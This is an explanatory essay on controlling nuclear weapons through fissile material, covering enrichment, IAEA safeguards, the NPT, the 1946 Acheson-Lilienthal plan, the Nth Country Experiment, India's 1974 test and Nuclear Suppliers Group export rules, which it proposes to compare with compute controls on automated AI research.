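# Controlling nuclear weapons through fissile material, and whether automated AI research has an equivalent

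## What fissile material is and how a material can be a control point

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Governments have used many means, including alliances, sanctions and secrecy, but the treaties and inspections they have built since the 1950s are based on controlling fissile material, which can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. Every nuclear weapon contains it, in practice as highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state cannot mine either one and has to make it in special plants. Inspectors can weigh what those plants produce, and the work leaves traces that outsiders can find. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, meaning an input that a dangerous activity requires and that others can restrict or monitor.

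### Two routes to the material

In fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it in two. This releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The operators of a reactor keep the chain reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more. In a weapon, each fission leads to more than one, and the reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second.

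Uranium has two main isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in mass. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, so no amount of it will explode. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so plants have to separate them by their small difference in mass. Nearly all enrichment plants today do this with fast-spinning machines called gas centrifuges.

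The other route starts in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium as a by-product. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Plutonium from a power station's fuel has a different mix of isotopes from plutonium made for weapons, and specialists have argued over how much that matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats almost all plutonium as usable in a weapon.

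### From natural uranium to weapon-grade

Friederike Frieß and colleagues describe the scale of enrichment in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% | feed for enrichment plants |
| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | below 20% | power reactors, mostly at up to 5% |
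| High-assay LEU, the upper part of the LEU range | 5–20% | proposed fuel for some small reactors |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20% and above | research reactors, naval reactors, weapons |
| Weapon-grade uranium, the top of the HEU range | usually over 90% | weapons |

Enrichment percentages are a misleading measure of effort, because most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, at 5% uranium-235. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 140. Removing another 105 brings the mixture to 20%, and removing 27 more brings it to 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so this calculation is simplified, but the conclusion holds.

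This is why the same plants can make material for both power reactors and weapons. Most power reactors need LEU, so nuclear power requires someone to enrich uranium, and anyone who can enrich it to 5% has most of what is needed to enrich it further. Reprocessing is easier to do without. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton points out that most states with nuclear power have chosen not to reprocess their used fuel. He also notes that reactors, enrichment and plutonium separation all began in a bomb programme and were put to peaceful use later.

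Power stations use fuel by the tonne and weapons need only kilograms, so an enrichment plant that is negligible commercially can still matter greatly for weapons. Based on figures in the appendix to Kristensen and Korda, Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had a combined capacity in February 2025 of less than 2% of that of a single commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands.

The line at 20% is partly a convention. Acton puts the practical minimum for a warhead at about 80%, while Frieß and colleagues cite studies which found that uranium enriched to little more than 10% could make a practical weapon. The IAEA has kept to 20%, and most national rules for guarding nuclear material follow it. The disagreement used to have little practical importance because hardly anyone wanted uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. Designers of small reactors now want it, and in September 2025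 Urenco, a British-Dutch-German enrichment company, received a licence to enrich uranium up to 10% at its American plant.

### The agency and the treaty

An American plan of 1946 to put the dangerous plants under international ownership was never adopted. The IAEA, established in 1957, was a more modest idea. Its statute gave it the jobs of spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy and checking that the help it gave did not serve military purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, consist of declarations by the state, measurements and inspections. At first they applied only to particular items, such as a reactor that a state had bought on condition that inspectors could visit it.

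The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made safeguards a general requirement for members without nuclear weapons. It counts as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. These states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting safeguards, the other members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and are promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

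The safeguards on these other members are comprehensive. The standard agreement gives the IAEA both the right and the duty to apply them to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. However, a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, chiefly to fuel submarines, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and keeps the material out of weapons.

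The five recognised weapon states have no comparable obligation. Each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists facilities and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect. Four other states have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving.

Safeguards cover almost every state but little of the world's weapon-usable material. They serve to limit the number of nuclear-armed states and barely affect existing arsenals. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), and in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025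 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that at the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Less than 1% of the HEU was under international safeguards: about 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes in France. A larger share of the plutonium, 165 tonnes, was under safeguards or some other monitoring. That figure includes about 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor, though the IPFM doubts that American inspectors still go.

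That asymmetry has always been a grievance, and the bargain is under strain. The treaty's members meet regularly to review it, and their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (*International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The European Union noted with "grave concern" that the IAEA could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material Iran had earlier declared at several facilities (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). In November members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

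### What inspectors look for, and how much of it

Safeguards deter a state from building a weapon by threatening to expose it early, while other governments still have time to react. They cannot stop it from building one. According to Acton, only military force has even a chance of doing that, and safeguards work more like a burglar alarm. So the IAEA needs some idea of how much missing material should set off the alarm, and how quickly.

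The IAEA measures amounts of fissile material against a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU). Since only the uranium-235 counts, 25 kg corresponds to 125 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment but only about 28 kg at 90%. Both figures allow for losses during processing, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Some experts think both figures are too high.

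The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon. It would take seven to ten days from plutonium or HEU already in metal form, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months from LEU or natural uranium. The IAEA deliberately makes these estimates pessimistic by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors use them to help decide how often to return.

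Much of the design of safeguards follows from this ordering. The full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich, so they do not apply to mines and ore processing. Beyond that point, the effort increases with the danger. The IAEA sets its highest detection goals for short routes to a weapon that involve separated plutonium, HEU, enrichment or reprocessing.

Fissile material production is a sensible place to concentrate controls because few states do it. About a decade ago, Acton reported that some 110 states had at least some ability to make the non-nuclear components for nuclear facilities, 71 states and Taiwan held more than a minimal amount of nuclear material, and only 15 states enriched uranium or reprocessed fuel. A control on components would have had to cover more than half the world's governments, whereas the plants that produce fissile material were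 few enough for inspectors and intelligence agencies to know most of them individually.

### Seven properties of a good chokepoint

Fissile material works as a chokepoint because it combines several properties, and another input might have only some of them.

- *Indispensable.* No nuclear explosive works without fissile material, whether it is a first fission bomb or an advanced thermonuclear weapon.
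- *Hard to make.* Developing enrichment on a useful scale is likely to cost at least a few hundred million dollars, on Acton's estimate, even for a state that starts from stolen designs.
- *Few suppliers.* The appendix to Kristensen and Korda lists significant enrichment plants in just fourteen states in 2025, several of them idle or of uncertain status.
- *Countable.* Outside a reactor the mass of each isotope stays the same, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to match the uranium-235 in its product and waste.
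- *Detectable.* Enrichment and reprocessing shed tiny particles, which inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces and sending the samples to a laboratory.
- *Stable threshold.* The physics of fission does not change as technology improves, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades.
- *Separable from ordinary use.* Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, so a country can have nuclear electricity without holding any HEU or separated plutonium.

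Some of these are more secure than others. That a weapon needs fissile material, and that mass is conserved across a plant, are facts of physics that no government or company can change. The difficulty of enrichment depends on the state of engineering, and the small number of suppliers depends partly on their decision not to sell, so both can weaken over time. Separability is the most awkward of the seven because it holds for the material but largely fails for the plant. LEU and HEU are plainly different substances, but the same centrifuges can make both.

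The nuclear cases, which run from the Manhattan Project to Iran in late 2026, test these properties, and the last two cases apply them to automated AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems do the engineering, run the experiments and generate the ideas that improve later AI systems. One of its inputs is compute, the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas.

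## The Manhattan Project, the 1946 control plan and the Nth Country Experiment

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, showed how hard it is to make fissile material. Soon after the war, American officials proposed to control nuclear weapons by controlling that material, because they expected the knowledge of how to build a bomb to spread regardless. Governments never adopted the plan, and some of its technical assumptions proved wrong. The officials' expectation about knowledge was more accurate, and a secret American experiment in the 1960s tested part of it.

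### Where the money went

By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.89 billion. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, published the breakdown below, which draws on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or item | Purpose | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington State | making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
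| Special operating materials | uranium, graphite and other supplies | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | general | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | back-up for the Hanford reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 84% of the Manhattan Project's money, about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. The Oak Ridge share includes a research laboratory, a headquarters and the site's utilities. The production facilities alone (the three enrichment plants and Hanford) cost about $1.4 billion, or 74% of the project's total.

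In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2013) uses these figures to argue that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. Nearly three-quarters of the spending seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs, so most of the money went on building a production system rather than running it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said much the same to Congress in 1945, when he testified that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone. In Wellerstein's view, German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme.

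The shares exaggerate how lopsided the task was, because the Americans were in a hurry. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, managers fixed the design of the plants before research on three unproven processes was finished, and they skipped the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally build first. Shutdowns and constant troubleshooting followed. A government with more time could have chosen one method and saved a great deal of money. But even after a rough correction that leaves out Oak Ridge and counts only the plutonium route, Hanford still cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos.

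A second caution is that the spending on material included some spending on knowledge, because part of the production bill paid for working out how to do something for the first time. Wellerstein points out that the American government's 1945 account of the project described the physics, which physicists in many countries already knew, and left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants. Many of the secrets worth keeping were therefore about how to make the material, and a latecomer who learned them would pay less than the Americans had. The figures are good evidence that production was the hard part with the methods of 1945, but not that it would stay equally hard.

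### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State announced a committee to study the international control of atomic energy, chaired by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. A board of consultants advised the committee on technical matters. It was led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Oppenheimer sat on the board and was the main author of its report, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The State Department published the report that March, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

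The consultants noted that about a dozen kinds of atom were known to undergo fission, but uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, which is slightly more common, could also yield an explosive, but only for someone who already had a good deal of uranium. The need for uranium gave the problem "definable boundaries". If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. Rich uranium ore also seemed to occur only in special geological formations, so they thought the area to survey and control was limited. They claimed only that this reasoning would hold for a decade or two. If other materials became dangerous later, they expected that adding them to a working control system would be easier than setting one up.

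*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* offered much less hope of controlling knowledge. It described the American monopoly as resting on knowledge and physical facilities. The knowledge would become widespread in time. Telling a rival the theory might save it a year or so, or nothing, and it would still need a major programme, "surely lasting many years", to produce weapons. But plants, stockpiles and skilled workforces take years to build up or hand over, so negotiators could put them on a schedule.

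The consultants unanimously rejected their starting idea, which was to let each country develop atomic energy for itself while inspectors made sure that nobody built bombs. Their main reason, set out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was political. Because the same plants served both peaceful and military purposes, an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. Rival governments would suspect one another of cheating, and that suspicion would itself be a strong reason to cheat.

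They also doubted that inspection was practical. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant the Manhattan Project had spent the most on, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able scientists would want such a job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and its staff could hardly search for a process whose principle they had never heard of.

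Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the dangerous activities. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would run all uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none gained a military advantage. It would lease material for safer uses and do its own research, partly to attract good scientists and partly to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it.

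International ownership would also make violations easier to identify. If nations ran their own mines and reactors, inspectors would have to show that a lawful operation had an unlawful purpose. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The consultants accepted that a government might hide one illegal operation, but thought the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too big to conceal.

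This scheme required a line between dangerous activities, which the Authority would monopolise, and safe ones, which it could leave to countries and companies. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* used a physical test, under which an activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not contribute to a weapon whatever its operators intended. Medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers passed easily, as did small research reactors. The consultants were less sure about power reactors but accepted as safe those that ran on specially treated fuel and made no new fissile material. Dangerous reactors would have to make that fuel and would generate power in the process, so the Authority would still own about half of all nuclear power.

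The list of dangerous activities covered uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production, as well as research and development in atomic explosives, which produces knowledge rather than material. The consultants did not propose a ban on such research, because they thought it would be hard to enforce and that ignorance of what was possible would be dangerous. They wanted the Authority to do the research itself and be the first to learn of new threats. Their plan therefore relied chiefly, but not only, on controlling material. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and thought that an agency that could not keep redrawing it would not deserve confidence.

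### Why governments did not adopt it

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but changed other parts of the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes these changes. Under pressure from mining interests, among others, he replaced outright ownership of uranium mines with a vaguer "dominion" over the ore. He insisted on free access for inspectors. He also wanted punishment for violators to be certain, so he proposed that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

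The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, with arrangements for control to follow. That would have disarmed the United States, the only country with bombs, before anyone could check on the others. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working, while opening Soviet territory to foreigners. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued until November 1949, two months after news of the first Soviet nuclear test.

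Baruch's changes did not help, and Summerscales thinks the Soviet government had been cautiously interested in the original version. But Wu's account makes it doubtful that the original would have succeeded. Gromyko attacked international ownership, the central principle of the consultants' plan, as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and objected that managers from an international body would interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union was also secretly working on its own bomb. A committee of scientists at the UN had found no technical reason that control would be impossible, but it had deliberately not considered politics.

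### How the technical assumptions fared

The claim that uranium is indispensable has held up. The consultants had doubted that anyone would soon release energy on a large scale by fusing light atoms, and the United States did so with a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but hydrogen bombs also need fissile material. Uranium proved less scarce than it had seemed in 1946, when the few known sources of good ore were chiefly the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. Prospectors then found uranium in unexpected places, and Summerscales writes that by the 1950s owning the world's mines was no longer workable. A state still needed uranium to make a bomb, but restricting the ore would not stop it from making one. The plants that enriched uranium or separated plutonium were a better place for controls.

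Another weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope of the same element to uranium-235 or plutonium. This would spoil the material for weapons but leave it usable as reactor fuel. A government would need an isotope separation plant to reverse the process. The consultants counted on denatured fuel to make national power reactors safe, although they warned that new discoveries might change this.

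Public discussion soon overstated what denaturing could do. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after publication, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, saying that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. They estimated that a government would need one to three years to build the necessary plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but might need only months if it already had the plants. They added that in some cases denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. Baruch told the UN in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing, and Wu found that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice.

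Low-enriched uranium is in effect denatured, but this protects against weapons use only while its owner has no enrichment plant. For plutonium, a 1962 test undermined the hope of making the material safe simply by changing its mix of isotopes. The United States successfully tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the unwanted isotopes than weapon-grade plutonium does, and kept this secret until 1977. The yield was below 20 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional information concerning underground nuclear weapon test of reactor grade plutonium*.

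The consultants noted that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of power. They thought this would quite probably always be true of enrichment plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller plants that used less power.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials had disagreed about how long secrecy would protect their monopoly. In 1945 two of the government's senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought 20 years more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Spies had passed information from Los Alamos to Moscow, though Wu thinks it is hard to say how much time this saved.

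Britain and France followed, and American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", whichever state came next. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The next spring, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains that the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no background in weapons could use unclassified sources to produce a credible design for a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily.

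The fullest account of the experiment comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that collects and publishes declassified documents. The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They read only open literature and could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They still needed security clearances, because under American law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as they created it. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give away an answer. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment lasted three, ending in April 1967, and took about three person-years of work.

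The laboratory declared the experiment a success, and James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the final report, said so when he introduced the secret briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies. A State Department notice for one briefing called the design "workable". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him and Selden that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

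The historian Wellerstein (2012) objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the public record contained no proof that the physicists had succeeded. Two reviewers at the laboratory had questioned the physicists' confidence in their predicted yield, and censors had removed most of what the reviewers wrote around that remark. The documents the Archive released in 2025 partly answer Wellerstein, because they contain an official verdict from the time. They do not contain the technical assessment behind it, so outsiders still have to trust the laboratory's judgment.

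Even if the laboratory's verdict was right, the result was only a design on paper. Nobody built the device or had to obtain any plutonium for it. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which their wartime predecessors did not. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. He also observed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding is much harder to pass on. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and by working alongside others who have it. A country that copied a good design would still need people with that skill, for both the weapon and the plants.

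The experiment's report also estimated the cost of the rest of the programme, and the main expense was producing the plutonium. A reactor and its associated plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Although three physicists could do the design work in a few years, producing the material still required an industry. These estimates were for an imaginary country, but they match the Manhattan Project's accounts in making material the main expense, and they were not distorted by a wartime rush.

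Governments still kept design information secret. The Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it finds it hard to fault that secrecy, which can still delay a newcomer and make it less sure that its weapon will work. But secrecy is a poor basis for an international control system, because inspectors cannot measure what a country's scientists know, and a state cannot give up what it has learned.

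### Inspection after all

By the end of the experiment, the United States and its partners were well on the way to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. In December 1953 President Eisenhower had launched Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared some nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His speech also proposed the agency that became the IAEA, which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. The IAEA inspects national plants but does not own them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later made inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

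The consultants had said that such a system offered no prospect of security, and its survival for more than half a century suggests that they were too pessimistic. But their problem was harder, because they wanted to keep bombs from every country, including the two great rivals of the day, and assumed that all of them would be competing. The treaty's inspections only had to cover countries that had agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

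The treaty also gave up the 1946 plan's "red light", under which discovering a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor would have been enough to prove a violation. Under the treaty, a state may own either one if it declares the plant and admits inspectors. Peaceful assistance could therefore bring a country much closer to a bomb without breaking any rule. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that first received such help and later built weapons.

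## India's 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive beneath the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from Cirus, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use what they sent for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured the right to inspect the reactor. The test led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form what is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and agree on common conditions for their exports.

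### How India obtained the plutonium

Canada offered India the Cirus reactor as foreign aid, and the two governments signed the agreement in 1956. Cirus ran on natural uranium, so India did not need to enrich its fuel. Such a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, does this well but is expensive to make, and the United States sold India about 20 tonnes of it. The reactor started up in 1960. A few years later India opened a reprocessing plant nearby and began separating plutonium from the used fuel, using a chemical method that the United States had made public.

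When Canada and the United States agreed to these sales, the IAEA did not yet exist. India also objected on principle to inspections that the nuclear-armed states did not accept for themselves. The suppliers therefore relied on India's promise to use what it bought for "peaceful purposes".

India described the 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. That idea was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers were testing nuclear explosions for excavation and for freeing natural gas, and the NPT promises its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But the same explosives can also be used as weapons. The United States had told India in 1970, and Canada in 1971, that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976. India had not broken the NPT, because it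 had never joined.

Canada and the United States had each controlled something India needed, but they lost most of that control once they delivered it. They could refuse to send more, but they could not get the plutonium back. After 1974, suppliers focused on the conditions a buyer had to accept before they shipped anything.

### The Zangger Committee and the London talks

The NPT already restricted nuclear exports. Article III.2 forbids members to supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not list the equipment, so fifteen governments met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to work out what the phrase covered, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), an American research centre. The group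 became known as the Zangger Committee after its chair, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Its members drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards.

In 1974 the Zangger Committee's conditions applied only to the exported item and the material made with it, so a buyer could run other plants without inspection. The committee also left out France, a major exporter that had not joined the NPT. In 1975 seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began private talks in London, and more joined over the next three years. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulates on the NSG's behalf, gives the group's own history of these talks. In 1978 the members published guidelines with their own trigger list, built on the Zangger Committee's work.

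Both groups still exist, with overlapping membership.

| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First met | 1971 | 1975 |
| Members in 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Task | interpreting the NPT's article on exports | setting wider conditions for nuclear trade |
| Lists | trigger list | trigger list and dual-use list |
| Know-how, such as reactor designs | outside its scope | within its scope |
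| Safeguards required of a buyer without nuclear weapons | on the exported item and material made with it | on all its nuclear activities |

Know-how matters because a country with good drawings may not need to import the equipment. The 2026 *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* of the NSG points out that the treaty's article on exports does not cover reactor design information.

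### The reprocessing sales of the 1970s

During the London talks, some suppliers were also selling their most sensitive technology. France had agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

American officials suspected that South Korea and Pakistan wanted plutonium for weapons, and they put pressure on both buyers and sellers. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and for help with nuclear power, and it gave up its plant in January 1976. Pakistan refused to give up its own. It also rejected a French proposal to change the design so that the plant would not produce pure plutonium, and France withdrew in 1978. By then Pakistan had received many of the drawings and had also begun working on enrichment.

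The German sale went ahead. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, had hoped to sell reactors to Brazil, but the American government would not allow it to include enrichment or reprocessing technology. In 1974 the United States had also stopped taking new orders for enriched fuel, which gave Brazil a reason to want its own supply. West Germany could win the contract by offering that technology. Financial and technical problems did more than diplomacy to limit the damage. Brazil had finished only one of the German reactors by 2000, and it never built the planned reprocessing plant.

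France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. In the United States, President Ford announced a temporary halt to domestic reprocessing in 1976, and President Carter extended it indefinitely the next year. Acton describes three policies that advanced nuclear states have followed: develop a technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it on conditions, or forgo it and encourage others to do the same. The United States adopted the third policy for reprocessing.

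Direct pressure from a powerful ally stopped the Korean sale and helped stop the Pakistani one. The guidelines were not published until 1978 and called only for restraint in selling such plants. They helped by weakening exporters' usual excuse that a competitor would make the sale anyway.

### How the rules tightened

The 1978 guidelines did not require a buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Some suppliers wanted this requirement, but others would not agree. A country could therefore buy an inspected reactor while running an uninspected one, and its engineers could apply what they learned at the first to the second. The imported fuel would also free the country's own uranium for other uses.

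The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. It resumed meeting after inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought ordinary industrial equipment abroad for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the members agreed to supply trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons only if those states had safeguards on all their nuclear activities, present and future. They also adopted a second list for dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses.

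Under today's rules, Canada could not have supplied Cirus to India on the 1956 terms, but the suppliers did not adopt the condition that prohibits such a deal until 18 years after the test.

Later changes dealt with buyers who met the formal conditions but still seemed suspect. Since 1994, a supplier has had to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. In 2004, the members agreed that each should have a "catch-all" power to control goods on neither list if they might be meant for a weapons programme.

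### One export request

Suppose a power company in a country without nuclear weapons wants new coolant pumps for its reactor, and the manufacturer is in an NSG member state. The manufacturer first checks whether the pumps are on a list. Pumps built specially to move coolant through a reactor are on the trigger list, so the manufacturer applies to its own government for an export licence. The application doesn't go to the NSG, which has no power to approve or refuse a sale. Each member decides under its own law.

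The licensing officials check whether the buyer's country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. If it does not, they should refuse the licence, with narrow exceptions such as an urgent safety need. If it does, they ask its government for formal assurances, since a promise from the power company would not be enough. The government must promise that nobody will use the pumps for a nuclear explosive, that safeguards will apply, that the country will protect the plant and its material against theft, and that any third country that later receives the pumps will give the same assurances. The officials must then judge whether the sale could still help a weapons programme. For an ordinary power station in a country with a clean record, they would normally grant the licence.

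Now suppose the order is for pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in many kinds of factory and also in centrifuge plants. Certain types are on the dual-use list. The officials ask who will use the instruments and for what, and they refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant. They also check whether another member has already turned down a similar order. If one has, they must consult that member first, so that a buyer cannot simply go from one supplier to the next, but they may still approve the sale. If the instruments fall just outside the list's technical limits but the buyer looks suspicious, the catch-all power applies.

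A buyer of an enrichment plant would face much stricter conditions. The guidelines in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011) require the buyer's country to belong to the NPT and comply with it fully. The country should also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, or, in the interim, a regional inspection arrangement. The buyer must agree not to enrich beyond 20% without the supplier's consent. The supplier should, as far as practicable, avoid handing over the knowledge needed to copy the plant's machines. Some commercial plants already worked this way. Acton notes that plants in the United States and France use Urenco centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement, in which the operator runs the machines without learning their secret design details.

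These procedures depend on the exporting government at every stage. The guidelines are not a treaty, the NSG has no secretariat or general budget, and its members decide by consensus. Nobody can penalise a member for a sale that breaks the rules. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station, citing safety grounds. Most of the other members had objected beforehand, but they had no power to stop it.

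### Whether assistance leads to weapons

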